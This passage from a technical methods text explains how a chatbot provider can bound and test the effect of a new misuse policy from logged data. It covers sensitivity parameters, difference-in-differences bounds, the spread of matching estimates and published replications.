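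With δ at 5 points, the old-rule rate is between 35 and 45 percent for previously flagged accounts in the policy group, and between 5 and 15 percent for the rest. The average for the whole group is therefore at least 0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 5 = 17 percent and at most 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 15 = 27 percent. Subtracting these from 15 gives an effect between −12 and −2 points. The calculation gives no reason to think the midpoint, −7, is more likely than −11 or −3, although readers may well assume it is.

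The bounds reach zero when δ is 7 points, so 7 is the breakdown value. A reader who disagrees with the choice of 5 can instead judge whether a hidden difference of 7 points is plausible. Ignoring the earlier flag moved the estimate by 3 points, from −7 to −4. Factors missing from the log would have to distort the estimate more than twice as much to reverse its sign.

The provider can set a different limit for each row. If it is confident that never-flagged accounts differ by at most 2 points, previously flagged accounts could differ by up to 14.5 points before the sign of the effect was in doubt, because 0.4 × 14.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 7.

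The limit can also be one-sided. If the provider chose the early regions because a fraud ring was active there, it would expect the policy group to have been at least as prone to misuse as similar accounts elsewhere. With the same 5-point cap, the group's misuse rate under the old rule would be between 22 and 27 percent, and the effect would be between −12 and −7 points. Knowing why the provider chose those regions could therefore halve the width of the interval without new data.

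The limit needs some supporting evidence. For polls, Dominitz and Manski suggest following up people who didn't respond and comparing past polls with election results, although this helps only if conditions have stayed similar. A provider can use data from the months before the change, when all the accounts were under the old rule. If accounts with the same history never differed by more than 3 points between the two sets of regions in the previous year, a limit of 5 seems reasonable. The argument is much weaker if something new, such as the fraud ring, prompted the rollout.

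### Limiting the odds ratio

A limit of 5 points allows the rate among previously flagged accounts to rise by an eighth, from 40 to 45 percent, but the rate among the others to rise by half, from 10 to 15 percent. Many analysts therefore prefer to limit an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a misuse rate of 40 percent means odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67.

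Suppose that in each row, the policy group's odds of misuse under the old rule are within a factor of 1.5 of the comparison group's odds. For previously flagged accounts, the policy group's odds are then between 0.44 and 1, a misuse rate between 30.8 and 50 percent. For never-flagged accounts, the rate is between 6.9 and 14.3 percent.

| Assumption about each row | Old-rule rate, previously flagged | Old-rule rate, never flagged | Old-rule rate, whole policy group | Effect (points) |
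|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate as the comparison group | 40% | 10% | 22% | −7 |
| Within 5 points | 35 to 45% | 5 to 15% | 17 to 27% | −12 to −2 |
| Odds ratio of at most 1.5 | 30.8 to 50% | 6.9 to 14.3% | 16.4 to 28.6% | −13.6 to −1.4 |
| None | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | −85 to +15 |

The upper end reaches zero at an odds ratio of about 1.7. An odds ratio is the same in both directions, so this figure also describes how strongly the rollout would have to favour or avoid accounts that would misuse the system under the old rule. Only avoidance threatens the conclusion here, because a policy group of unusually well-behaved accounts might have had a low misuse rate even without the policy.

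For comparison, previously flagged accounts had odds of 40/60 of being in the policy group and the others had odds of 60/140, a ratio of 1.56. A hidden trait linked to the rollout a little more strongly than that could erase the effect, but only if it also predicted misuse perfectly. A weaker predictor of misuse would need a stronger link to the rollout.

### Rosenbaum's sensitivity parameter

Rosenbaum developed a version of this idea for matched pairs. If two accounts in a pair are alike in every way that matters, either was equally likely to be the one under the new rule. His parameter Γ (gamma) allows for a hidden difference between them by setting the largest factor by which the odds of coming under the new rule may differ between two accounts that look the same in the log. With Γ = 2, either account's chance of being the one under the new rule can be anywhere from one third to two thirds.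 If the odds for accounts that look the same never differ by more than a factor of Γ, the odds ratio in each row can't exceed Γ either.

The analyst then tests the hypothesis of no effect, assuming the worst hidden difference that Γ allows. As in McNemar's test, only pairs with exactly one misuser count. The misuser is the policy account in B of these pairs and the comparison account in C of them. If the policy has no effect, the chance that the misuser in such a pair is the comparison account is at most Γ/(1 + Γ). The worst-case p-value is the probability that the misuser is the comparison account in C or more of the B + C pairs when the chance in each pair is at this maximum. The analyst raises Γ until this p-value reaches 0.05 and reports that value of Γ.

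In the worked example, the result isn't significant even at Γ = 1, when there is no hidden difference. With four times as many accounts and random pairing within each row, the provider could expect about B = 40 and C = 68. The one-sided p-value would be about 0.005 at Γ = 1 and would reach 0.05 at a Γ of about 1.2. That is well below 1.7, the breakdown value at which the bounds reach zero, because Rosenbaum's test accounts for chance and the breakdown value doesn't.

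Kireyev reports Γ for his study of refusals, treating values of at least 3 as strong and values below 1.5 as suggestive at best. Γ exceeds 3 in six of his 13 main cells under one of the two matching designs.

| Model and pool | Matching design | Γ | Matched estimate (points) | Main estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky) | Text and score | 6.34 | −30.6 | −17.4 |
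| GPT-4o-mini (WildChat, ordinary) | Score only | 4.94 | −13.1 | −1.0 |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | Score only | 4.22 | −32.8 | −11.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky) | Text and score | 3.31 | −11.9 | −13.4 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, ordinary) | Text and score | 3.21 | −8.0 | −7.6 |
| Koala-13b (LMSYS) | Score only | 3.13 | −16.0 | −3.1 |

The three results from matching on score alone are less reassuring than they look, because that design ignores the wording of the prompts and so leaves it as a hidden confounder. In Kireyev's main estimates, which adjust for wording, the effects for GPT-4o-mini and Koala-13b are much smaller and not distinguishable from zero. A Γ of 3 or even 5 is evidently possible when the omitted characteristic is the text the model was responding to.

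The other three results are more convincing because the pairs already had similar wording. To explain them, a confounder would have to multiply the odds of refusal by more than 3 among people who sent nearly the same prompt. But McNemar's test treats pairs as independent, and a few persistent users can supply many of the pairs in the WildChat data, so these values may be too high.

### Bounds for before-and-after data

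Bounded-variation assumptions also work when the provider has misuse rates from before the change. Manski and Pepper (2018), in *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, used them to study American laws that let people carry handguns, after dozens of studies had failed to agree. For example, they compared Virginia, which passed its law in 1989, with Maryland. They assumed a limit on how much the two states' crime rates, or the changes in those rates, would have differed without the law, rather than assuming no difference. They found that the laws appeared to increase some crimes and reduce others.

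Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, set out the three comparisons behind that work. Suppose the provider knows that in the month before the change, 21 percent of the policy group and 17 percent of the comparison group misused the system. Afterwards the rates were 15 and 19 percent. There are three simple ways to fill in the policy group's missing old-rule rate:

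- It stayed at its earlier level, 21 percent, so the effect is −6.
- It equalled the comparison group's current rate, 19 percent, so the effect is −4.
- It rose by 2 points, as the comparison group's rate did, to 23 percent, so the effect is −8. This is the difference-in-differences method, and its assumption is called parallel trends.

These can't all be exactly right, and perhaps none is. The provider might instead assume that the missing rate was within 3 points of the first figure (18 to 24 percent), 5 points of the second (14 to 24 percent) and 2 points of the third (21 to 25 percent). Only rates from 21 to 24 percent satisfy all three assumptions, so the effect is between −9 and −6 points. If tighter limits had left no rate that satisfied all three, the provider would have learned that at least one assumption was wrong.

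*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) bases the limit on how the groups' trends differed before the change. One of its restrictions, as *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) explains it, assumes that the departure from parallel trends after the change was at most M times the largest departure before it. If the gap between the groups never moved by more than 1.5 points in a month before the change, setting M to 1 turns the estimate of −8 into a range of −9.5 to −6.5. The range reaches zero when M is 8/1.5, or about 5.3, which is the breakdown value.

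Another of their restrictions assumes that any earlier divergence between the groups would have continued in roughly a straight line, and limits the departure from that line. If the policy group's rate had been rising by 1 point a month relative to the comparison group's, extending the line would give a missing rate of 24 percent and an effect of −9 points. Allowing a departure of up to 2 points either way gives an effect between −11 and −7 points.

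*Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) argues that a single estimate from an extrapolated trend is enough if the trend fits the earlier data well, and recommends Rambachan and Roth's bounds if it fits badly. A good fit helps, but it can't show that the trend would have continued without the change.

Breakdown values can be small in practice. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) applied the first restriction to its estimates of how AI search affected activity on the discussion site Reddit. The estimated effects lost statistical significance when M exceeded 0.30 for daily comments and 0.50 for the number of people commenting each day. A departure from parallel trends a third as large as the biggest earlier one would therefore put the result for comments in doubt.

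### When close matches are missing

Some accounts in the policy group may have no close counterpart under the old rule. Suppose 10 of its 100 accounts send about 500 messages a day, and no comparison account sends more than 400. The provider could drop the ten accounts, but the estimate would then describe a different group. It could also assume that the misuse rate changes only gradually with the number of messages. This is a smoothness assumption, which takes the form

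|m₀(x) − m₀(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′),

where m₀(x) is the old-rule misuse rate for accounts with characteristics x, d is the distance between two sets of characteristics, and L limits how fast the rate can change.

If comparison accounts with 400 messages have a misuse rate of 12 percent, and the rate changes by at most 2 points for every 50 messages, the rate at 500 messages is between 8 and 16 percent. Accounts with 500 messages are a tenth of the policy group, so this uncertainty adds only 0.8 points to the width of the interval for the whole group, compared with 10 points if we assume nothing about their rate. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) develops bounds with and without this kind of assumption for logged data in which the old system never took some of the actions the analyst wants to evaluate.

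Even when every kind of account appears under both rules, matches in a real log are only approximate. The econometricians Timothy Armstrong and Michal Kolesár assume a limit on how fast outcomes can change with the matched characteristics, calculate the largest bias that limit allows, and widen the confidence interval to cover it. They also show that if the limit is loose enough, the best estimator matches each unit to its single nearest neighbour. This gives some support to one-to-one matching, which otherwise seems wasteful, though their version can use the same comparison account more than once.

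However, smoothness doesn't protect against hidden confounding, because it only limits how much accounts with different recorded characteristics can differ. Γ and δ limit the differences between accounts whose recorded characteristics are the same.

### Adding the margin of error

The bounds in the worked example treat the observed misuse rates as exact, but the log has only 300 accounts, so the ends of the interval are uncertain. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes that Manski and Pepper reported no margin of error, because their data were averages for whole states. A provider has data on individual accounts, so it should report a margin of error.

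Guido Imbens and Manski devised a standard way to do this in 2004. Their confidence interval is designed to contain the true effect 95 percent of the time, wherever it lies within the bounds. An ordinary interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, because the estimate could be too high or too low. If the bounds are far apart, the true effect can't be close to both, so only an error at the nearer end could make the interval miss it, and extending each end by 1.645 standard errors is enough. As the bounds get closer together, the required extension rises to 1.96 standard errors.

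The standard error at each end of the −12 to −2 bounds is about 4.5 points, the same as for the reweighted estimate. The bounds are wide enough to use the smaller multiplier, so the interval extends 7.3 points beyond each end, from about −19.3 to +5.3. It includes zero, so with 300 accounts the provider can't claim that the policy reduced misuse. With 16 times as many accounts and the same rates, the interval would be about −13.8 to −0.2, which only just excludes zero. More data would bring the interval closer to −12 to −2 but could not make it narrower than that.

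*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of recent work, describes a related advantage of Rambachan and Roth's intervals. Analysts often test whether trends differed before a change and proceed if the test finds no difference, but poor data make that result more likely. Rambachan and Roth's intervals tend to widen when the earlier trends are uncertain, so poor data weaken the conclusion instead of making the assumption look safer.

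### Why the matching range is different

The matching range covers the estimates that different matchings give. Readers can easily mistake it for identification bounds, which cover the true effects that the assumptions allow.

If there is overlap and no unmeasured confounding, the effect is point-identified. If the misuse rates in the example were exact, the effect would have to be −7. The matching range would still be −23 to +11, even in a log a thousand times larger with the same proportions. A perfectly balanced matching can therefore give an estimate, such as +11, that can't be the true effect under these assumptions.

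If there is hidden confounding, the true effect may lie outside the range. Suppose the fraud ring in the early regions was so active that 40 percent of the policy group would have misused the system under the old rule. The effect of the new rule would then be 15 − 40 = −25 points, which no one-to-one matching in the example can produce. The new rule could also have increased misuse, even though the narrower range from the largest balanced comparison group, −10.3 to −1.0, contains only reductions. If 12 percent of the policy group would have misused the system under the old rule, the new rule raised misuse by 3 points.

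Morucci and Rudin warn readers not to use their method to measure hidden confounding. They add that a narrow range doesn't mean the result is safe from such confounding, especially when the estimated effect is small.

In the worked example, the matching range equals the worst-case bounds, −85 to +15, when comparison accounts can be reused without limit. This happens only because each row of the comparison group contains at least one account that misused the system and one that did not, so the search can match every policy account with either kind. If none of the never-flagged comparison accounts had misused the system, the matching range would have been narrower, but the worst-case bounds would have stayed the same.

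### When bounds can replace a single estimate

A provider could report bounds in place of a single estimate if the whole interval describes one fixed group of accounts, which in the example is the 100 accounts in the policy group. If an analyst drops accounts that are hard to match, or drops different accounts for each end of the interval, the interval no longer bounds one effect.

Each relaxed assumption also needs a numerical limit that the provider can defend. A critic can check a statement like "accounts with the same history differed by at most 3 points in each of the last 12 months, and we allow 5", whereas "the groups were broadly similar" isn't enough. Bounds cover only the failures they allow for, so those in the example still assume that accounts don't affect each other. Errors in the misuse flag and users who leave would need their own limits.

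The interval should include sampling error, which in the example changes −12 to −2 into −19.3 to +5.3.

Finally, every effect in the interval should lead to the same decision. Suppose the provider will keep the rule for these accounts if it reduces misuse at all. With 4,800 accounts and an interval of −13.8 to −0.2, it should keep the rule, and a best guess of −7 would not change that decision. But suppose the rule drives away so many legitimate users that it is worth keeping only if it cuts misuse by at least 4 points. The bounds of −12 to −2 include effects on both sides of that threshold, so more accounts alone can't settle the decision. The provider would have to justify a limit of 3 points or less, or accept some risk of being wrong.

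Dominitz and Manski suggest minimax regret for such cases, which means choosing the option with the smaller worst-case regret. Regret is the loss from a choice that turns out to be wrong. If the provider keeps the policy and the true effect is −2, the benefit is 2 points below the threshold. If it withdraws the policy and the true effect is −12, it gives up a benefit 8 points above the threshold. Under this rule, the provider would therefore keep the policy. This is a reasonable way to choose, but it isn't evidence that the effect exceeds 4 points, so the provider should report the interval as well as the decision.

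### Whether bounds are too wide to be useful

The most common complaint about bounds is that they are too wide to act on, and bounds of −85 to +15 clearly are. Dominitz and Manski agree that analysts can be too cautious, and describe decisions that ignore credible information as "nihilist". If the provider applied minimax regret to the worst-case bounds, it would keep the policy, but mainly because every account in the policy group might have misused the system without the policy. Nobody believes that, so it shouldn't influence the decision.

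Each assumption added to the worst-case bounds narrows the interval, and the analyst can show by how much. The interval of −85 to +15 points narrows to −12 to −2 if the provider assumes that similar accounts differed by at most 5 points, and to a single estimate of −7 if it assumes that they didn't differ at all. Anyone who finds the wider interval unhelpful still needs a reason to believe the stronger assumption.

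A better criticism is that a limit such as 5 points is somewhat arbitrary. An analyst who wants a clear result could choose 5 and report a reduction, while one who doubts the policy could choose 8 and report that the sign is unknown. Writing the limit down before seeing the outcomes helps, as it does with balance limits. Reporting the breakdown value helps more, because it lets readers apply their own limit. Dominitz and Manski's 2026 paper proposes a more gradual limit, so that a difference of 5.0 points isn't treated as possible and 5.1 as impossible. The decision maker gives each possibility a degree of membership between 0 and 1 and multiplies its regret by that number, though someone still has to choose the numbers.

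Bounds can also be too narrow. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes an analysis that pooled several cohorts and found a positive effect. Under Rambachan and Roth's first restriction, the effect appeared robust, even to departures larger than the whole visible difference in earlier trends. But the pooling hid steep trends in some of the cohorts, and without those cohorts the effect was close to zero. The straight-line restriction instead gave bounds too wide to be informative. A provider that pools all its early regions could make the same mistake, so it should check each region's earlier misuse rates before using the pooled figures to set a limit.

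## Is the spread between matchings noise or bias?

Analysts who report a single estimate usually treat differences between the estimates from good matchings as chance variation, which the standard error should cover. Morucci and Rudin treat them as a separate source of uncertainty that standard errors don't include. Which view is right depends on how the analyst arrives at a matching. The differences are noise if the analyst draws partners at random, but they can be bias if some unnoticed rule picks the partners, and more data won't remove that bias.

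### Where a difference between two estimates comes from

Take two matchings, a and b, that include every policy account and meet the same balance limits. The policy group's misuse rate is the same in both, so the estimates can differ only because the matched comparison groups have different misuse rates, Ȳa and Ȳb. Morucci and Rudin split that difference into three parts:

Ȳa − Ȳb ≈ β₁(x̄a − x̄b) + β₂(ūa − ūb) + β₃(ε̄a − ε̄b).

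Here x stands for the recorded characteristics, u for the unrecorded ones and ε for chance. A bar means an average over the matched comparison accounts, and each β measures how strongly that ingredient is related to misuse under the old rule. The formula is approximate because it treats those relationships as straight lines. (The estimate subtracts the comparison group's rate, so a higher Ȳ means a lower estimate.)

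Recorded characteristics contribute nothing to the spread if both comparison groups have exactly the same averages. But two matchings can be equally unbalanced in opposite directions. In the worked example, a limit of 0.10 on the standardised difference allows 36 to 44 previously flagged accounts in the matched comparison group. These accounts have a misuse rate 30 points higher than the rest, so a group with 44 of them should have about 2.4 more misusers than a group with 36. The two estimates would then differ by about 2.4 points, even though both matchings pass the balance check with the same score.

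The contribution of chance depends on how much misuse varies among accounts that look alike. Morucci and Rudin show that its expected size is at most

√(Var(Ȳa) + Var(Ȳb)),

which is about 5.5 points for matched groups of 100 in the worked example. If two analysts choose matchings without seeing the outcomes and their estimates differ by 3 or 4 points, chance is therefore a sufficient explanation.

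The part for unrecorded characteristics is not generally a measure of hidden confounding. Morucci and Rudin suggest that different estimates from equally balanced matchings could be a sign of such confounding, but they warn against using the range to measure it except when the recorded characteristics predict the outcome so well that little is left to chance.

A more basic problem is that both groups in the formula come from the comparison accounts, whereas hidden confounding is a difference between those accounts and the policy group. Suppose a fraud ring operates only in the early regions. No comparison account belongs to it, so ūa and ūb are both zero. The ring therefore biases every estimate by the same amount and doesn't change the spread between matchings.

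### Random matchings and extreme ones

In the worked example, estimates from random, perfectly balanced matchings have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Both ends of the matching range are more than six standard deviations from the average of these estimates.

Now suppose the provider has 100 times as many accounts, with the same mix and the same misuse rates.

| | 300 accounts | 30,000 accounts |
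|---|---|---|
| Reweighted estimate | −7 | −7 |
| 95% interval | −15.8 to +1.8 | −7.9 to −6.1 |
| Standard deviation between random matchings | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Matching range | −23 to +11 | −23 to +11 |

With a hundred times as much data, the random spread falls to a tenth of its size, like other sampling errors, but the matching range stays the same. A large log can therefore give a very precise estimate and still have a wide matching range.

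The range stays the same because the search selects accounts by their outcomes, and a larger log gives it proportionally more accounts to select from. In the smaller log, the matching that gives +11 uses 40 previously flagged comparison accounts, of which 4 misused the system. All 20 of the accounts it leaves out misused the system, so the 40 it uses clearly don't represent previously flagged accounts under the old rule.

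The range is still useful, though, because real matching software doesn't usually draw at random.

### When an arbitrary choice is also a biased one

Software that breaks ties by file order picks older accounts first if the log is sorted from earliest to latest sign-up date. Suppose older accounts also misuse the system less. Of the 60 previously flagged comparison accounts, the oldest 40 include 12 misusers and the newest 20 include the other 12. Of the 140 never-flagged accounts, the oldest 60 include 3 misusers and the newest 80 include 11.

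The software picks the oldest accounts in each row and gets 15 misusers, the same number as in the policy group, so the estimated effect is zero. If the policy group has the usual mix of old and new accounts, the right answer is still −7 points. The 7-point difference is bias, and it would be just as large with 30,000 accounts.

The log contains account age, but the analyst didn't match on it, so it is effectively an unrecorded characteristic in this matching. The matching software created the imbalance in age. There is no hidden confounding in the usual sense, because age has nothing to do with which accounts came under the new rule.

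Comparing the result with random matchings would reveal the problem, because an estimate of zero is 2.8 standard deviations from the average of the random draws in the small log and 28 in the large one. Zero is well inside the matching range of −23 to +11, so checking only that range would miss the problem. The range does show that a bad selection rule could have distorted the estimate much more than this.

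### What would narrow the range

If an analyst needs n accounts from a row of the comparison group that has N accounts, M of which misused the system, the matched accounts can include as few as n − (N − M) misusers, or none if that number is negative. They can include as many as M or n, whichever is smaller.

Matching on better predictors of misuse narrows the range of estimates. Suppose a risk score from before the policy change divides the 60 previously flagged comparison accounts into 30 high-risk ones with 21 misusers and 30 low-risk ones with 3. If the policy group's 40 flagged accounts split evenly between the two kinds, matching on the score narrows the range from between −23 and +11 to between −22 and +4. Most of the narrowing is at the top, because the search can no longer fill the flagged half of the group with accounts that had no misuse. Matching on a characteristic that doesn't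 predict misuse would barely narrow the range, however well the analyst balanced it.

The range also narrows when there are fewer spare comparison accounts. Suppose the provider had only 115 comparison accounts, 45 of them previously flagged, with the same misuse rates as before. The range would be −10 to +2, but the standard error of the reweighted estimate would rise from 4.5 to 4.9 points, so the provider would report a much narrower range while knowing less about the policy.

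The analyst can also limit the distance within pairs, which leaves each policy account with fewer possible partners. *MultiObjMatch* (Han and Pimentel, 2024), a guide to software for weighing matching goals against each other, notes that close pairs make estimates more precise and less sensitive to unmeasured bias. How much the limit improves the range depends on what the distance measures. A distance that gives equal weight to time zone and past violations will exclude many harmless pairings and allow some bad ones.

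One way to choose the weights is to fit m₀, the model of misuse under the old rule, to some of the comparison accounts, then match the policy group with the remaining comparison accounts on the model's predictions, called prognostic scores. This also addresses a difficulty that Morucci and Rudin raise about the decomposition. If we knew β₁, we could choose the best of several equally balanced matchings, and a prognostic score estimates something close to β₁.

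### Agreement between matchings can hide a shared error

Even if 1,000 random matchings give nearly the same estimate, all of their estimates may be wrong. Hidden confounding is one possible reason. *Balanced, Yet Still Biased* (Bräuer, 2026) describes another that occurs even when the analyst has recorded every confounder.

For most characteristics, more accounts are near the middle of the distribution than at the edges. An unusually quiet or busy account therefore tends to get a partner slightly closer to the middle. Suppose two policy accounts send 10 and 90 messages a day and their partners send 20 and 80. Both groups average 50, so their means are perfectly balanced. But if the risk of misuse rises with the square of the number of messages, from 1 percent at 10 messages to 81 percent at 90, the average risk is 41 percent in the policy group and 34 percent in the comparison group. A policy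 with no effect would therefore appear to raise misuse by 7 percentage points.

Wan's argument that mismatches within pairs cancel over many pairs holds here for the number of messages but not for the risk of misuse.

Bräuer simulated data with four characteristics, no hidden confounding and an outcome that depended strongly on the square of one characteristic. With samples of 500, two standard nearest-neighbour methods gave average estimates of about 2.5 and 5 times the true effect, and neither had converged on it even with samples of 10,000. The errors were smaller in absolute terms than these multiples suggest, because the true effect was only about 6 percent of the outcome's standard deviation. But a provider looking for a change of a few points in misuse would face a similar problem, because even a modest error can be large relative to a small effect.

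Strict limits on distance reduced the bias but discarded 60 percent of the observations in the smallest samples and 14 percent in the largest. Discarding observations was harmless in the simulation because the effect was the same for every unit, but in a real log it would change which accounts the estimated effect applied to. Bräuer's preferred remedy keeps all the units and chooses later matches to offset earlier mismatches. If one account gets a partner that is too busy, the next similar account is more likely to get a quieter one.

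### Ten replicated papers

The best-known evidence that matching choices matter in practice is Morucci and Rudin's replication of ten papers in the *American Journal of Political Science*. They reran each paper's tests in six ways, five using different matching methods and one using regression without matching. For about 90 percent of the tests, at least one method gave a statistically significant result and at least one did not. For about 62 percent, whether the estimated effect was positive or negative depended on the method.

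Morucci and colleagues' paper on robust tests reports lower figures from an earlier version of the same exercise. Of 68 tests, 64.7 percent had mixed significance, and 5.9 percent were significant in both directions. The 5.9 percent is lower than the 62 percent because it counts only sign changes where both results are significant, not every change of sign.

Neither version explains why the share with mixed significance rose from 64.7 to about 90 percent. Both versions list 68 tests, so the number of tests is not the reason. The later version drops subclassification, which groups units with similar scores, and adds the unmatched regression in its place. That change may explain some of the increase.

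The average rate at which any two methods agreed on significance, given as 40.5 percent in the earlier summary, also looks wrong. Six yes-or-no results form 15 pairs, and at least 6 must agree. If about 35 percent of the tests were unanimous, average agreement must have been at least about 61 percent. Perhaps the calculation counted failed runs as disagreements.

Even the solid figures are weaker evidence about equally good matchings than they first appear. A test counts as mixed if one method falls just short of significance. On one test, the methods that ran gave z-statistics of 2.26, 2.41, 1.69, 2.66 and 2.31. All five point the same way, but 1.69 is below the usual threshold of 1.96. A change of sign can also reflect a small difference. In one of the ten papers, every z-statistic was between about −0.7 and +0.4, and estimates that close to zero will often fall on either side of it. Two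 papers also supply more than half of the 68 tests, so "90 percent of tests" doesn't mean nine papers out of ten.

The matchings also often differed in quality. The main text counts a characteristic as balanced if the groups differ by less than 0.5 standard deviations, which is a very loose limit. The supplement gives the limit as 0.1, which is probably the one used, since the supplement describes the calculation in more detail. Under the 0.1 limit, one method in one paper balanced about 80 percent of the characteristics, while another method in the same paper balanced about 20 percent.

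The most striking disagreement was also between poorly balanced matchings. On one test, a method that minimises total distance gave a z-statistic of 27, and a method based on integer programming gave −1.6. The first balanced a third of the characteristics and the second balanced none, so an analyst who checked balance should have rejected both.

Some methods also change the target population. Coarsened exact matching drops treated units without a match, so its estimate can differ from the others simply because it describes different people. The estimates in the replication therefore vary because of chance, differences in recorded characteristics, and differences in who is being studied. The replication is good evidence that published results depend on the choice of method, as Kireyev's estimates did for chatbot refusals, but it doesn't measure how much the estimates would vary among matchings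 that all met the same strict standard.

### Foreign aid and bone fractures

Morucci and Rudin come closer to measuring that in their reanalysis of a 2011 study by Richard Nielsen and colleagues, which asked whether sudden cuts in foreign aid lead to armed conflict. Each observation is one country in one year. Conflict occurred in 7.6 percent of the 393 observations with a severe cut and 2.8 percent of the 2,234 without one.

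The original study matched on propensity scores, among other methods, and could use the same comparison observation more than once. When Morucci and Rudin required matchings exactly as good as the study's, the range shrank to the original estimate. When they loosened the limits by 20 percent, the range included zero. They recommend loosening the limits by 5 to 10 percent but tried nothing below 20, so the result at their recommended tolerance is unknown.

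They then used each comparison observation at most once, dropped the limit on total distance and kept the limits on balance. The estimates ranged from about −7 to +7 percentage points, and both ends of that range would have been statistically significant under the usual tests.

This repeats the worked example with real data. The whole comparison pool contains about 63 country-years with conflict. To reach −7 points, the matched group must include about 57 of them, and to reach +7 it must include almost none. Morucci and Rudin found that many of the observations the search had swapped came from the same countries in different years. The matched group at one end of the range included Turkey in 1984, when there was conflict, and the group at the other end included Turkey in 1981, when there was none. Matching exactly on country would therefore not have solved the problem.

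The matchings at the two ends were also slightly less balanced than the original. In them, the treated and comparison countries still had noticeably different distributions of infant mortality and income per person, which had differed greatly before matching. The search had allowed fractional pairs, and rounding them slightly broke the balance limits.

The range alone doesn't seem enough to support Morucci and Rudin's suggestion that these data may be insufficient to determine whether aid affects conflict. If an analyst drew 393 comparison observations at random, the estimate would vary with a standard deviation of only about 1 point, so an estimate near either end of the range would be extremely unlikely. The range is better evidence that the result depends on how closely the pairs must match, since it collapsed under the original limits and widened when the limit on distance was removed.

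The study of smoking and bone fractures, in which every acceptable matching gave a p-value below 0.01, used a much tighter design. Morucci and colleagues added up the differences in age, weight, height and body mass index within each pair and capped the total at 6, the smallest limit that still left a partner for every smoker. Adding years to kilograms is crude, but the limit left few chances to swap one partner for a very different one. The effect also had to be fairly strong for every matching to give such a low p-value.

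### How much other choices matter

Choosing a matching is one of many decisions in an analysis, and it may not be the most important. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025) had 146 research teams estimate three times how much DACA raised the share of eligible people working full-time. DACA is an American programme that gives some immigrants who arrived as children permission to work. The teams could use any method, so the study did not test matching specifically.

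In the first round, the organisers gave the teams only the question, the survey to use and some background. In the second, they also specified the treated group, the comparison group and the basic design. In the third, they supplied a cleaned dataset as well.

| Round | Median estimate (points) | Middle half of estimates | Median standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 3.0 | 1.4 to 5.1 | 0.7 |
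| Same design | 3.2 | 1.5 to 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Same design and data | 5.0 | 3.1 to 5.8 | 1.8 |

The middle half of the estimates spanned 3.7 points in the first round, 4.3 in the second and 2.7 in the third. The study's headline figures of 3.1, 4.0 and 2.4 give more weight to the more precise estimates. With a standard error of 0.7, chance alone would produce a middle half about 0.9 points wide even if the teams had used different samples, which they had not. In the first round, the reported standard errors therefore accounted for only a small part of the disagreement between competent analysts. By the third round, the disagreement was about as large as expected from the standard errors.

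That comparison makes the third round look slightly better than it was, because the standard errors had more than doubled. The overall fall in variance was also not statistically significant, because a few teams still reported extreme results, including one of −81 points.

In the second round, teams that followed the written instructions should all have ended up with about 17,400 people, but the middle half of the teams reported samples of 19,000 to 48,000. When the organisers handed over the cleaned data, nearly all the samples agreed and the median estimate rose from 3.2 to 5.0. Written definitions may also not be enough to make two analysts at a chatbot provider study the same accounts. They face similar choices about whether shared logins count as one account, how long an earlier flag stays relevant and what to do with suspended users.

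### A sequence of checks for a log analyst

The analyst should choose the target population before matching and save it as a file with the code that produced it. In the worked example, the target population is all 100 accounts under the new rule. If some of them have no acceptable partner, the analyst should count and describe them, because a matched group without them may represent what Han and Pimentel call "a different, ambiguous population".

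The next step is to tighten the balance limits while the outcomes are still hidden. Han and Pimentel's software produces a series of matchings, each of which can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on another, so the analyst can see how many policy accounts a stricter limit would drop or how much further apart the pairs would be. At this stage the analyst should also plot the difference within each pair against the policy account's own value. If quiet accounts consistently have busier partners and busy accounts have quieter ones, the matching has the problem Bräuer describes, even if the averages are well balanced.

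Once the limits are final, the analyst can generate perhaps 1,000 matchings by shuffling the file and breaking ties at random, and add the outcomes only after saving them all. In the worked example, about 95 percent of the estimates should be within 5 points of −7. If the matching that the provider had planned to report is far outside that spread, as with the software that favoured old accounts, something other than chance determined its pairs. If the random estimates cluster away from the reweighted one, some imbalance probably remains. The spread is only a rough guide, because shuffling doesn't give every acceptable matching the same chance.

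The search for the extremes comes last because it uses the outcomes. If both extremes have the same sign, as in the fracture study, no choice of partners within the limits can reverse the result. If they have opposite signs but the random matchings agree closely, the choice of matching is no reason to distrust the provider's estimate or standard error. The provider should also report the range and the rule that picked the partners, so that readers can see how much depended on that rule.

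The analyst should also check which accounts the matchings at the two extremes use. If one end consists mostly of old accounts and the other mostly of new ones, account age belongs in the matching. But by then the analyst has seen the outcomes, so a new matching on age would no longer be blind. The provider should report it as a follow-up and, if possible, repeat it on a later group of accounts whose outcomes nobody has looked at.

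## What the policy changes in the logs themselves

The new rule can change how the log records misuse, and no choice of matching corrects for that. Every matching that keeps the whole policy group includes the same 15 flagged accounts. If 25 of the group's 100 accounts actually misused the system, and the comparison group's flags are correct, every estimate from these matchings overstates the reduction by 10 percentage points.

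An analyst who wants a single estimate has to correct errors in the records before matching. One who reports bounds can instead set a maximum size for each error. The matching range doesn't account for these errors, because the search changes the comparison accounts but leaves every flag as recorded.

### When the flag catches less misuse

A new rule can make the misuse flag less accurate. Users may reword requests that the model refuses, and the classifier may not recognise the new wording. The provider may also update the classifier along with the policy. Some classifiers read the model's answer as well as the user's request, so they may label a conversation that ends in a refusal as harmless even if the user wanted the same thing as before. In Anthropic's self-assessment system, the model judges its own conversations, so changing the model also changes the classifier.

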